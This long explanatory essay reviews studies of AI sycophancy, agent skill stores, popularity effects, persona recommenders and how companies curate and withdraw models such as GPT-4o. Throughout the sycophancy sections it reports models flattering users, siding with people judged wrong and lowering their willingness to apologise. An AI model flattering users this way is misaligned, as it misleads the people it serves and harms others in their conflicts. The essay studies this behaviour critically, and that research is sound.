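The main worry is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher measure it strictly in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, the published version of their study of warm models. They ask a model each question with and without a wrong answer that the user claims to believe, and measure how many more errors it makes when the wrong answer is included. Personal advice seldom has a correct answer to check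 against, so studies of advice use looser measures, such as how often an agent approves of what the user did.

### How a flattering agent wins a comparison

Nadia enjoys agreement as soon as she reads it, but bad advice may take weeks to harm her. Suppose she has quarrelled with her sister and asks two agents what to do. The flattering agent tells her she was right, which is worth 8 points to her that evening, but she doesn't call her sister and the quarrel drags on, which later takes away 6 points. The frank agent suggests that she apologise, which is worth 5 points and does no later harm. With these invented numbers, the frank agent serves her better, by 5 points to 2. But if Nadia has seen only a share q of the later harm when she chooses between the agents, she values the flattering one at 8 − 6q and prefers it whenever q is below one half.

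Testing the agents on more quarrels would average out random errors in her ratings, but not this error, which favours the flattering agent every time. To correct it, she would have to wait for the consequences or ask the agents about old quarrels whose outcome she already knows.

*The supply and demand of AI sycophancy* (Caprini, Goldberg and Jimenez Duran, 2026) registers an experiment to measure the effect of this delay. In it, 800 Americans would answer multiple-choice questions, see an AI answer that agrees or disagrees with theirs, and rate it. Half would learn the correct answer before rating and half afterwards. If people who don't yet know the correct answer rate agreeing answers higher than people who do, the difference would show how much of an agent's rating comes from their not knowing.

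### What people pick after trying the alternatives

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) gave people a choice much like Nadia's. They asked 500 American adults to describe a personal situation they wanted advice on and discuss it with three agents, for three rounds each. One agent supported the user's view, one stayed impartial and one questioned it. All three ran on GPT-4o with the same instructions about tone and format, and participants knew them only as Models A, B and C.

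When the researchers asked participants which agent they would most want to keep talking to, 54.6 percent chose the sycophantic one, compared with the 33.3 percent expected by chance. These people were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say their choice gave the most useful advice. People who picked the challenging agent were more likely to say its advice was the most objective.

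Participants had tried every option and had no names or descriptions to mislead them, so they chose under better conditions than most real menus offer. But three rounds are too few to show whether advice is good or bad, and the researchers didn't track what happened to people after they chose. Over 45 percent picked something else, which is a good reason to keep offering the other agents.

In a separate three-week experiment, the same team assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging agent, or to no agent. Those with an agent had twelve conversations with it, on topics the researchers chose because the user might be doing something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship. Compared with people who had the neutral agent, those with the sycophantic one felt better understood by it and found it more helpful. They also became less satisfied with their real social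 life (5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 for the neutral group), although they spent as much time with other people as before.

The difference is small, and the researchers had registered it as an exploratory measure. It is still a drawback that someone choosing between agents would be unlikely to notice. If Nadia enjoys her friends slightly less this month, she has little reason to think her mail assistant is the cause.

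### Advice about conflicts

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found larger effects on how people see their own conflicts. They first tested 11 models on 11,587 questions and statements. On average, the models approved of users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. The test included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51 percent of cases.

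Three experiments with 2,405 participants measured the effects of such approval. In two of them, people imagined being the person at fault in one of these conflicts and read a reply that approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, people discussed a real conflict of their own with an approving or disapproving model for eight rounds. The table shows how answers differed between people who got approval and people who got disapproval.

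| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, replies in different tones | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, reply credited to a person or an AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real conflict, live conversation | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the imagined conflict. After a disapproving reply, 75 percent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent after an approving one. Yet participants rated the approving replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality. In the experiments with different tones and with live conversation, they were also 13 percent more willing to return with similar questions after an approving reply.

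The tone of the reply, whether warm and humanlike or neutral and machine-like, made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make up. Switching from Friendly to Efficient may therefore do little for Nadia's quarrel with her sister if both presets take her side.

These experiments had no neutral condition, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. The gaps in the table therefore combine the effects of approval and of being told you were wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues compared a sycophantic agent with a neutral one in a further study of 1,099 people. After one conversation, the sycophantic agent hadn't made people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. The disapproving replies could therefore explain much of what Cheng and colleagues found, although the two teams didn't measure quite the same things.

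In the real conflicts, nobody knows who was in the wrong either, so some of the people who became more certain may have been right to. On the other hand, eight rounds is a short exposure, and Dana Calacci, a researcher who was not involved, told Scientific American (*AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*) that sycophancy tends to get worse the longer people use a model.

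### Shared opinions and shared personality

People might like an agreeable agent because it praises them or because it expresses opinions like theirs. Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2025), in *Bytes of a Feather*, studied agreement on public questions, where the agent isn't judging the user. They had 1,000 people in the United Kingdom spend three to five minutes talking with an agent about a topic such as space exploration or higher taxes for the rich. They randomly assigned the agent to argue for or against the proposal under discussion, and to speak like an extrovert or an introvert.

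People rated agents that shared their opinion as more competent, trustworthy, warm and satisfying to talk to. On a scale where 1 is a perfect relationship, the link between a shared opinion and the rating was 0.19 for competence, 0.22 for trust and 0.16 for satisfaction. These links are modest, but they appeared after a few minutes of conversation about subjects the researchers had chosen for being fairly mild.

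A shared personality didn't have this effect. Introverts and extroverts rated the extroverted agent about equally, but introverts rated the introverted agent lower than extroverts did. Eder and colleagues suggest that an introvert may find it tiring to keep a conversation going with a hesitant partner. If Nadia is quiet, a quiet preset isn't necessarily right for her.

Matching a user's personality may matter more when the agent copies all of it. *People Affiliate more with AI that Resemble to Themselves* describes an experiment in which people felt much closer to an agent that mirrored their scores on five personality traits than to one that reversed them. The two results can both be right, because feeling close to an agent differs from trusting its competence.

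Participants in the British study also rated agents that agreed with them as more persuasive, but changed their opinions more after talking to one that disagreed. This is partly because someone who already supports space exploration has little room to move towards an agent that supports it too. Still, if a user wants to hear the best case against her view, her impression of which agent argues well would mislead her.

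Each participant met only one agent, so participants rated agents but didn't choose between them. These ratings and the choices that Ibrahim and colleagues observed make it likely that opinion would influence a real choice, but they don't show by how much.

### Evidence that flattering advice can still help

Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reported much more reassuring results. In March 2026 they gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of thirty, including how much to invest, how much money to share with a stranger and how much tax somebody owes. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided either without help, after up to four minutes with an ordinary chatbot, or after up to four minutes with a chatbot told to make them confident in their leaning. Most decisions affected how much participants earned.

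The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, since 62 percent of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning. But it reduced the gap between the choices of people with opposite leanings by 0.22 standard deviations, about a fifth of the 1.03 gap without a chat. It also made answers to questions with a correct solution more accurate, by 0.12 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers who made predictions about the result, 82 percent expected the gap to grow.

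With the more sycophantic chatbot, 77 percent of the considerations were supportive, and the gap was about the same as with no chat. The extra flattery therefore cancelled the benefit of the advice but did not make people more extreme than they would have been alone.

Participants showed no sign of wanting more sycophancy either. They rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on a five-point scale. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to ask for the same chatbot again, a choice that took effect for a few randomly selected participants. These differences are tiny, and the last could be due to chance.

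Conlon and Schwardmann think people know chatbots flatter and allow for it. Participants who used AI at least weekly moved further from their leanings than those who used it less, which fits this explanation. If an agent adds two points to its rating of every plan, Nadia can learn to subtract two. But she can't correct for an agent that gives every plan a ten, because the rating doesn't depend on the plan.

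An experiment in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) is closer to that case. In it, 557 people tried to discover a hidden rule with an AI's help, in a version of a classic puzzle. In the original puzzle, people learn that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a rule and must work out the rule. Someone who guesses "even numbers rising by two" and then sees 8, 10, 12 becomes more confident, although the rule may be any three rising numbers. In the experiment, an ordinary model hindered discovery and inflated confidence about as much as one told to be sycophantic.

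United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes a mathematical model in which a chatbot that keeps validating a user's hunch gradually makes her more confident in it, however sceptical she was at first. But in the thirty decisions, 38 percent of the considerations the ordinary chatbot raised went against the user's leaning, and it often supplied facts the user didn't have. Whether flattering advice does harm seems to depend on how many opposing considerations and new facts come with it.

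### Why the results differ

The disagreement about what people prefer is smaller than it looks, because the experiments compared different agents:

| Study | Subject of the conversation | Alternative to the agreeing agent | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim and colleagues | A personal situation | A neutral agent and a challenging one | 54.6% chose the agreeing agent |
| Cheng and colleagues | A conflict with another person | An agent that disapproved | Higher ratings for the agreeing agent |
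| Eder and colleagues | A public question | An agent with the opposite opinion | Higher ratings for the agreeing agent |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Mostly economic decisions | An ordinary chatbot, already sycophantic | Slightly lower ratings for the more sycophantic agent |

People may well like the amount of agreement that ordinary chatbots already provide and dislike much more or much less. The live conversations about real conflicts are consistent with this, since the sycophantic model there approved about as often as leading commercial models did. If this is right, Nadia probably wouldn't pick an extremely flattering agent from a menu, but she might well pass over one that was franker than the default.

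The topic matters too. Someone working out a tax bill wants the right number, while someone describing a fight with her sister may mostly want sympathy. Participants in the economic experiment were more likely to want a chatbot's help with questions that were complex or had a correct answer, and less likely to want it with moral questions. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that flattery might do more harm where a person's identity is involved, as in politics or conflicts between people.

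The studies also define harm differently. Cheng and colleagues asked whether people still meant to apologise, and compared approval with disapproval. Conlon and Schwardmann looked at what people decided, and compared advice with no advice. Conlon and Schwardmann's main result isn't clearly a benefit on questions without correct answers. If Nadia is generous and her brother is careful with money, an agent that moves both towards the middle may make each act less like themselves. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants became more confident that they had made the best decision for themselves, but the people whose quarrels Cheng and colleagues studied became more confident too.

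### Asking for flattery, or asking to be contradicted

Nadia can still want the wrong thing when she writes her own goals, since she can write "be encouraging and take my side" as easily as she can pick Friendly. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* describes sycophancy as extreme helpfulness, because a model that assumes the user is right will seem helpful. An agent that follows her instructions very closely has the same weakness.

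Nadia may also get flattery she didn't ask for. Jiang, Guo and Wu (2026) found that models shifted towards people's opinions during conversations, and shifted more when the models had personal information about them. Exchanges about personal stories were the most likely to prompt a change, in the people as well as the models. If Nadia fills her custom instructions with her history and views so that the agent knows her better, it might also agree with her more.

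A user who writes her own goals can ask in advance to be contradicted, and this can work. Ibrahim and colleagues made their challenging agent by adding a hidden earlier exchange in which a user told the model to point out flaws in the user's reasoning. Making a neutral agent took more effort. The model still produced validating language when it had no instruction about whose side to take, so the researchers added a second step to remove that language from every reply. A user who can only write instructions may therefore find it easier to get a challenging agent than a neutral one.

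Such an instruction helps because Nadia can write it on a calm day, before she has anything to defend, while someone who picks an agent in the middle of a quarrel chooses when agreement is most tempting. But she can delete the instruction, or tell the agent on Friday night that she just needs someone on her side. The agent then has two sincere requests from the same person, and the later one isn't automatically the better guide to her values. Nadia could settle this beforehand by writing that the agent should comfort her that evening and raise its objections the next morning.

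A preset could contain the same commitment, so this advantage isn't unique to writing your own goals. Both options depend on Nadia already knowing that she tends to pick agents that flatter her. If she believes her agent is impartial, she has no reason to ask it to contradict her.

### Respecting the pick or protecting the person

Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that offering a choice of styles probably won't be enough and that companies will have to make the models themselves less sycophantic. Cheng and colleagues want regulators to consider requiring tests for sycophancy before release. Both proposals would limit what Nadia can pick, partly for her own good, which philosophers call paternalism.

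The first argument for leaving Nadia alone is that people said they chose these agents to feel understood, and they did feel understood. Someone who phones a friend after a bad day may want only comfort, and she hasn't made a mistake by choosing a kind friend over a critical one. The average effects on satisfaction with social life were also small. A company that decided Nadia needed more criticism would be applying its own idea of a good life while knowing much less about her life than she does.

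This argument assumes that people know what they have picked, and often they don't. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, found that people saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeing ones as highly biased. In the experiments on conflicts, participants often called the sycophantic model objective, fair or honest. A person has chosen well by her own standards if she wants comfort and knows she is getting it, but not if she thinks she has heard an impartial verdict.

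Telling people the truth about an agent would correct this mistake while respecting their choice, but it might not be enough. In a study by Cheng and colleagues, people trusted a reply less when they were told it came from an AI than when they thought a person had written it, but it influenced them just as much. A warning that the agent tends to take the user's side would be more specific and might work better.

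Other people's interests give a stronger reason to intervene. Nadia's sister didn't pick the agent, but she doesn't get an apology because of it. Restricting the agent to protect her isn't paternalism, just as it isn't paternalism to limit drivers' speed to protect pedestrians. Ibrahim and colleagues add that small effects can matter when hundreds of millions of people use these systems. But harm to others justifies restrictions only where it is reasonably clear, and the evidence so far is mostly people's stated intentions and messages they wrote in imagined conflicts.

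An agent could also fit the amount of flattery to the person. LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy* describes an MIT project whose researchers doubt that sycophancy is always harmful. They distinguish numerical sycophancy, where a model moves its answer towards what the user believes, from verbal sycophancy, which is flattery and reassurance. An unsure new employee might benefit from verbal encouragement that would irritate an experienced manager, but it seems neither would benefit from a wrong sales figure.

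A company could use this distinction to let Nadia choose the tone while keeping the facts and main objections the same in every preset. Several results suggest that this would prevent much of the harm. Rathje and colleagues traced people's more extreme attitudes to one-sided facts, and their enjoyment to validation. In Conlon and Schwardmann's data, the balance of arguments predicted people's choices better than flattery did. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) points out that an assistant can be supportive and still offer criticism.

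However, tone and content are hard to separate completely. Models trained to be warm made more factual errors, even though nobody had trained them on false answers. The British participants also liked agents for sharing their opinions, which is a matter of content. Nadia might prefer an agent that only comforts her, even if one that also explains her sister's side would serve her better.

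## How agent stores and recommenders narrow the choice

Nadia can read the names of ChatGPT's seven presets in a few seconds, but agent stores have far too many entries for that. *Skills Are Not Islands* (2026) reports that SkillsMP, a store of ready-made instructions for agents, had 1,640,440 entries on 6 June 2026. At ten seconds each, reading them all would take her about 190 days nonstop.

Because long lists can also put people off choosing, stores use search, categories, rankings and ratings to show each user only a few entries. This splits Nadia's loss from choosing badly into two parts. If *s* is the best agent among those she sees, then

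V(m) − V(p) = [V(m) − V(s)] + [V(s) − V(p)].

She loses V(m) − V(s) because the store didn't show her the best agent it had for her, and V(s) − V(p) because she didn't pick the best of those it showed. A good ranking can keep both losses small, even in a store with a million agents. If the ranking is bad, a huge catalogue may be no better for her than ten agents drawn at random.

### What the stores contain

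Most of the newer stores offer skills, which are replacing Google's Gems, rather than complete agents. A skill is a set of reusable instructions, which can include code, and an agent loads them when a task requires them.

| Store | What it lists | Entries | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Store | Custom versions of ChatGPT | 334,000 (2024) | GPTs due to retire on 11 December 2026 |
| skills.sh | Skills for several agents | 40,285 (February 2026) | Running in February 2026 |
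| ClawHub | Skills for the open-source agent OpenClaw | 68,096 (July 2026) | Running in August 2026 |
| SkillsMP | Skill files from the code-sharing site GitHub | 1,640,440 (June 2026) | Running in August 2026 |

The GPT Store figure is the number of GPTs that *GPTs Window Shopping* (2024) collected, so the store may have held more. The counts for skills.sh and ClawHub come from *Agent Skills* (Ling, Zhong and Huang, 2026) and *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026). *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) reports scans of ClawHub and SkillsMP that ran until 25 August. ChatGPT users now browse a directory of plugins, but OpenAI warns in its *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ* that someone who can use a public GPT may not have access to the plugin that replaces it.

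A large store can still have few entries for a particular need. Ling and colleagues classified 54.7 percent of the skills on skills.sh as software engineering and only 698, or 1.7 percent, as team communication, the category closest to Nadia's mail. The choice of store also matters. In *Inside the Skill Market*, Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026) gathered 11,497 software engineering skills from four stores and found only 6.3 percent of them in more than one store.

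Many entries don't work. Before reaching that total, Cao and colleagues discarded 2,067 skills, 15 percent of the relevant ones, because their authors had deleted the files. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, tested 400 randomly chosen MCP servers, which are programs that connect agents to outside tools. Only 48.8 percent completed a first connection, and 37.5 percent never started. In a hand-picked list, 66.7 percent connected. A store can therefore help the user by hiding most of its catalogue, if the hidden entries are broken.

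Many of the remaining skills are copies. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills*, compared 137,470 skills and found that 66.8 percent had at least one close relative, usually by a different author. They estimated that the collection contained only 56,043 distinct ideas. They tested their detector on 300 pairs, half of them real copies, so it may make more mistakes in a store where almost all pairs are unrelated. But there are also signs of copying on skills.sh, where 46.3 percent of skills shared a name with another.

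Copies make the best version of a skill harder to find. Zhu and colleagues examined families of similarly named skills and found that 67 percent of the skills had a better alternative in the same family, by their measure of quality. Ling and colleagues point out that copies also divide the feedback. If ten people would have rated one skill, two may rate each of five copies, leaving none with enough ratings to stand out.

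### How popularity feeds on itself

Agent stores offer many options, but use is concentrated in a small share of them. *A First Look at GPT Apps* (2024) found that over 80 percent of the GPTs in two stores had fewer than 100 conversations. On ClawHub, the top 10 percent of skills received 47 percent of the downloads, averaging about eight times as many per skill as the rest.

This could just mean that some skills are better. But 78 percent of ClawHub's skills had neither a star nor a comment, so users have little besides downloads to judge them by. Xiong and Zhang also tested whether skills with more downloads in June were more likely to remain listed in July. The relationship reversed when they looked only at skills created before late March. A skill can stay listed without being good, but the relationship shouldn't reverse like this if downloads are a reliable sign of quality.

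Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) separated popularity from quality in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. About 14,000 people visited a website where they could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands for free. Some saw only the names of the songs and bands. The rest were in one of eight separate worlds and also saw how often earlier visitors to their world had downloaded each song. Every world started with the same songs and no downloads.

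The hits were bigger in the worlds with download counts, and they differed from world to world, so quality alone did not decide which songs won. One song ranked 26th among people who saw no counts, first in one world with counts and 40th in another. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the songs in between could rank almost anywhere. When the researchers also sorted the list by downloads, success became more unequal and less predictable.

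An agent's early luck can last when users favor agents with more downloads. Suppose two equally good agents start with no downloads, and each new user picks one with a probability proportional to its downloads plus one. If the first user picks agent A, the second picks A with probability 2/3, and if the second does too, the third picks A with probability 3/4. After 100 users, every split from 0–100 to 100–0 is equally likely, so one of the two agents has at least 75 users about half the time. If users chose by coin toss instead, a split that uneven would happen less than once in a million tries.

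The effect could be stronger for agents than for human freelancers, who have limited hours, because a company can run as many copies of a popular agent as customers want. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) describes new sites where people can hire agents. Anyone can add an agent cheaply, checks are limited, and clients struggle to judge an agent before it has a long record. Agents that get their first customers by luck may therefore keep attracting most later customers.

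A ranking doesn't always steer people. *The Basic B**** Effect* (Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 348 people chose 10 to 15 films, books or podcasts at a time from catalogues of 150. The researchers listed the items in random order, in an order chosen by ChatGPT, or in an order ChatGPT personalised. The order made almost no difference to how unusual or varied people's choices were. But these people could browse the whole catalogue, probably knew many of the titles and had to choose at least ten. Someone who wants one mail skill from a store of thousands has more reason to take the first that looks suitable.

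A store could find out how much its ranking matters by showing a small share of users a shuffled list. If an agent does well at the top of the normal list but poorly in the shuffled one, its position explains much of its success. Shuffling would also give new agents a chance to be seen.

### When the software picks

ChatGPT's plugin directory has lists such as Popular and New & Noteworthy, and ChatGPT may also suggest a plugin during a conversation, according to OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT*. Once Nadia has installed plugins, she can name the one she wants. If she doesn't, ChatGPT automatically uses any that seem relevant, so the model selects which plugin author's instructions it follows.

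Ling and colleagues describe a common way for an agent to choose a skill. The agent's system prompt contains the names and short descriptions of the available skills. The agent compares these with the user's request, picks a skill and follows its full instructions. A badly described skill may never run, even if its instructions are good.

Authors therefore have a reason to write descriptions that attract the model. OpenAI's developer guidelines, *Plugins*, ban descriptions that try to make the model prefer one plugin over another, descriptions that would trigger a plugin too broadly, and tool names such as "pick_me" and "best". Under these rules, an author can still try many honest descriptions and keep the one that the model picks most often.

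Companies can route requests between whole models in a similar way. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT sent each request either to a fast model or to one that reasoned for longer. OpenAI said it trained this router partly on when users switched models and which answers they preferred. Routing saves the user almost all the effort of choosing, but if she doesn't know which model or skill answered, she can't easily learn which one suits her.

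### A recommender that learns which persona suits a user

*Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) describes CODuel, a recommender that learns from a person's choices which persona she prefers. The menu has six mathematics tutors, each with its own system prompt: a rigorous prover, a tutor who works through examples, a Socratic guide, one who uses intuition and analogies, a concise cheat sheet and a patient step-by-step coach. For each of a student's 24 questions, CODuel shows answers from two tutors, and the student picks the one she prefers.

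Before generating any answers, CODuel uses a separate model to rate how well each tutor's style fits the question, since the same student may want a proof for a definition and numbered steps for a calculation. CODuel combines these ratings with its estimates about the student.

At first, that belief comes from earlier students. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 percent of them preferred proofs and 60 percent preferred examples. Those who prefer proofs choose a proof over an example 80 percent of the time, and the others choose the proof 30 percent of the time. If a new student picks the proof, the probability that she prefers proofs rises from 40 percent to 0.32/(0.32 + 0.18), or 64 percent. If she picks a proof again, it rises to 83 percent. CODuel does something similar with several overlapping groups, and reserves some probability for students who are unlike any earlier student.

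CODuel then chooses the next two tutors. It may show a slightly worse pair if the student's choice would reveal enough to improve later pairs. It also checks whether data from earlier students has helped it predict choices. If not, CODuel ignores the other students and learns only from the current one. In a simulation where students' tastes had nothing in common, leaving out this check made the results 13 percent worse than learning from each student separately.

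Puech and colleagues score the system by its regret, which is how much less the two answers shown are worth in total than two copies of the best available one. Suppose the best tutor for a question is worth 0.9 to a student, the second best 0.8 and the other four 0.5 each. Showing two of the weaker tutors gives a regret of 2 × 0.9 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.8. Showing the best two gives 0.1, which is unavoidable because the system must show two different tutors. The weaker pair's excess regret is the difference, 0.7.

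The table shows how much of the excess regret of random pairs each method removed, for three groups of new students asking about new topics:

| How the system chose the two tutors | Eight new student profiles | Students with mixed traits | Mixed traits and personal quirks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pair that suited earlier students best, for everyone | 5% | 17% | 22% |
| Learning from each student alone | 30% | 27% | 28% |
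| CODuel | 48% | 44% | 46% |
| Each student's own best pair, known only afterwards | 76% | 66% | 68% |

The first row resembles a "most popular" list and helped least. Learning from other students was useful mainly when CODuel could also identify how the current student differed from them.

The last row is the most relevant to picking an agent yourself. A student who knew her two best tutors from the start could have kept them for all 24 questions and done much better than CODuel. So a recommender like this is most useful to people who don't know what suits them, or who would pick badly. The scores also don't count the effort of reading 48 answers instead of 24.

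However, a language model simulated the students from written descriptions and chose between the answers. Two of the researchers judged 204 of the same comparisons. The model agreed with them 74 and 73 percent of the time, and they agreed with each other 70 percent of the time. This suggests that the model plays a described student about as well as another person could, but real students may be less consistent or change their minds during a lesson. The model's choices were also the measure of how good each answer was, so the researchers couldn't detect cases where the preferred answer was the worse one.

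### What the system optimises

CODuel searches for the answers a student will choose. Puech and colleagues point out that those answers may not teach her the most, and suggest that a real tutor should also measure learning. For example, a student might always prefer a cheat sheet and then fail the exam. A recommender that predicted her choices perfectly would then give her the wrong tutor more reliably than a less accurate one would.

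Stores have the same problem with whatever they use to rank agents. In this invented example, three agents could handle Nadia's mail:

| Agent | Opened per 100 views | Average rating | Revenue per 100 views | Value to Nadia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charming | 12 | 4.8 | €6 | 55 |
| Careful | 5 | 4.4 | €4 | 80 |
| Premium | 4 | 4.2 | €20 | 60 |

Ranking by clicks or ratings puts Charming first, ranking by revenue puts Premium first, and only ranking by fit puts Careful first. Clicks mostly measure how attractive the name and description are, because people click before they have used the agent. Users rate agents after some use, but flattering agents can get high ratings, and the average includes people who may want something quite different from Nadia. Revenue is related to fit only if users can tell whether the agent is serving them well.

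Under OpenAI's guidelines, plugins that are very useful in practice and highly satisfying to users may get better placement in the directory or appear as suggestions. This is a better standard than clicks, though it depends on how OpenAI measures usefulness. The guidelines also prohibit advertising in plugins and selling digital products through them, which removes some reasons to build a plugin that users don't need. Such reasons were common with custom GPTs. *GPTs Window Shopping* found that many builders who promoted their GPTs on an outside store wanted to bring visitors to their blogs or paid services.

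A store could measure fit more directly by testing agents on each user's past decisions, as in the trial with Nadia's invitations, and ranking them by how often their choices match the user's.

### When an agent chooses for you

Nadia could also ask an AI agent to pick for her. Matz and colleagues studied what this does to people's tastes. In their first study, they drew 50 pairs of pages that each of 1,000 American Facebook users already followed. GPT-4o chose one page from each pair, either knowing nothing about the person or knowing their age, gender, ten other pages they followed and a summary of their posts. For comparison, the researchers also picked a page from each pair at random.

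Both agents chose pages that were more popular than the random picks. Distinctiveness, meaning how rare a person's choices are, fell by 0.21 standard deviations with the generic agent and 0.08 with the personalised one. These effects are small, and random picks are an imperfect baseline because a person choosing between two pages she likes might also lean towards the more popular one.

The second study compared agents' choices with people's own. The 348 people who chose films, books and podcasts made 12,097 picks, and two agents each chose the same number of items for each person. One agent had no information about the person, while the other had a summary of their past ChatGPT conversations.

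| Compared with people's own choices | Generic agent | Personalised agent |
|---|---|---|
| Distinctiveness | 2.20 lower | 0.74 higher |
| Variety of topics | 0.29 higher | About the same |
| Variety in the personalities the items appeal to | 0.29 higher | 0.18 lower |

The figures are again in standard deviations. The generic agent had a very large effect on distinctiveness, presumably because it gave nearly everyone the same well-known titles. The personalised agent chose less popular items than people chose for themselves, so delegating a choice doesn't always make it more ordinary. But the range of items this agent picked for each person was somewhat narrower.

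The personalised agent also didn't reliably preserve differences between people. Those with unusual tastes were generally no more likely than others to get unusual picks. Agents that were given a person's actual choices, such as the films they had chosen, were better at matching unusual picks to unusual tastes, especially when they chose a whole list at once. But their choices were less distinctive and less varied overall.

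A similar pattern in how people choose AI agents would strengthen the popularity effect, though these studies didn't examine that choice. If thousands of people ask a generic assistant which mail skill to install and it recommends the best-known one to nearly all of them, that skill's download count rises further. An assistant personalized to Nadia might find a less popular skill that suits her better, but it might also keep suggesting skills much like the ones she already has.

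## The power of whoever sets the menu

Whether Nadia scrolls through a store, trusts its ranking or asks an assistant to pick for her, she gets an agent that a company has approved. The company can also change or remove that agent after she chooses it. Much of this also applies to people who write their own goals, because their instructions run on somebody else's model.

### What a curator decides

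A curator decides who can have which agent. When OpenAI launched its always-on dots in September 2026, it left out Pro subscribers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. University labs need OpenAI's approval to use GPT-Rosalind, a model for life sciences research. When OpenAI brought GPT-6 to ordinary chats in October, most paying subscribers got a version called Sol, while people on the free and Go plans got one called Luna, so two users who leave ChatGPT on its default style may be talking to different models.

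The curator also sets limits that no agent on the menu may cross. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe this order of authority: the company's root rules, which nobody can override in any conversation, then system instructions, the product developer's instructions, the user's instructions, and finally OpenAI's guidelines. In October 2025, the company added a root-level section that discourages language that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant, even if they think of it as a companion. This section applies to every preset and to any custom instructions Nadia writes.

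The curator also names the options and can change one without renaming it. ChatGPT subscribers could choose how long GPT-5.2 spent thinking before it answered, with settings that included Light, Standard and Extended. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI reduced the thinking time for Light and Standard because users preferred faster answers, and reduced it for Extended by mistake. It restored the Extended setting on 4 February and explained the changes in an entry dated that day. For 25 days, people who had picked Extended for their hardest questions got less thinking under the same label.

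During those weeks, on 22 January, OpenAI also rewrote the system prompt for GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality to make it more conversational. The change affected even people who had never opened the settings. Since many people keep the default, a change to it probably reaches more users than a change to any preset.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and kept it as ChatGPT's default for 451 days. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. Thousands of people protested within hours, many under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI brought the model back within days as an option for paying subscribers.

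Selecting GPT-4o didn't guarantee getting it. In late September 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system could switch models during conversations about sensitive or emotional topics, whichever model the user had selected. OpenAI said it was sending conversations with signs of acute distress to models that would handle them better, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. Some users still resented the switching. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit posts, paraphrases one who complained of picking a model and having ChatGPT use whatever it felt like.

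On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) gave two weeks' notice that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good. It said that newer models had improved, that users could now choose styles such as Friendly, and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

That percentage is a poor measure of how many people preferred the model. Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026) reported that only paying subscribers had a model selector at the time. If the percentage covers all users, it includes everyone on the free plan, who couldn't have chosen GPT-4o. Even 0.1 percent is 100,000 people for every 100 million users. When a curator makes an agent hard to reach, low usage partly reflects that decision.

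Wu collected 61,846 posts with the #keep4o hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026 and used a language model to classify them. About 40 percent of the posts that were clear enough to analyse gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, and some gave two. Of the posts with reasons, 37 percent mentioned trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship, 31 percent the way the model responded, 29 percent users' rights and 28 percent the lack of an equivalent. Only 2.3 percent of the analysed posts were mainly about alternatives. Most of these people evidently didn't regard Friendly as a replacement for GPT-4o. But the posts can't show how widespread the feeling was, because these people chose to post under a protest hashtag and all the posts came from 6,270 accounts, about ten each.

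*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyses 1,482 English posts from 381 accounts in the first nine days of the protest. About 27 percent expressed attachment to the model, and 13 percent expressed reliance on it for work or other practical tasks. Of the posts that described the change with words like "forced" or "imposed", 52 percent made claims about rights, compared with 15 percent of posts with mild or no language about losing a choice. Lai takes this as a sign that removing the choice turned private disappointment into a collective protest. The evidence is thin, because only 31 posts used the strongest language, and saying that a company forced a change on you is already close to making a claim about your rights.

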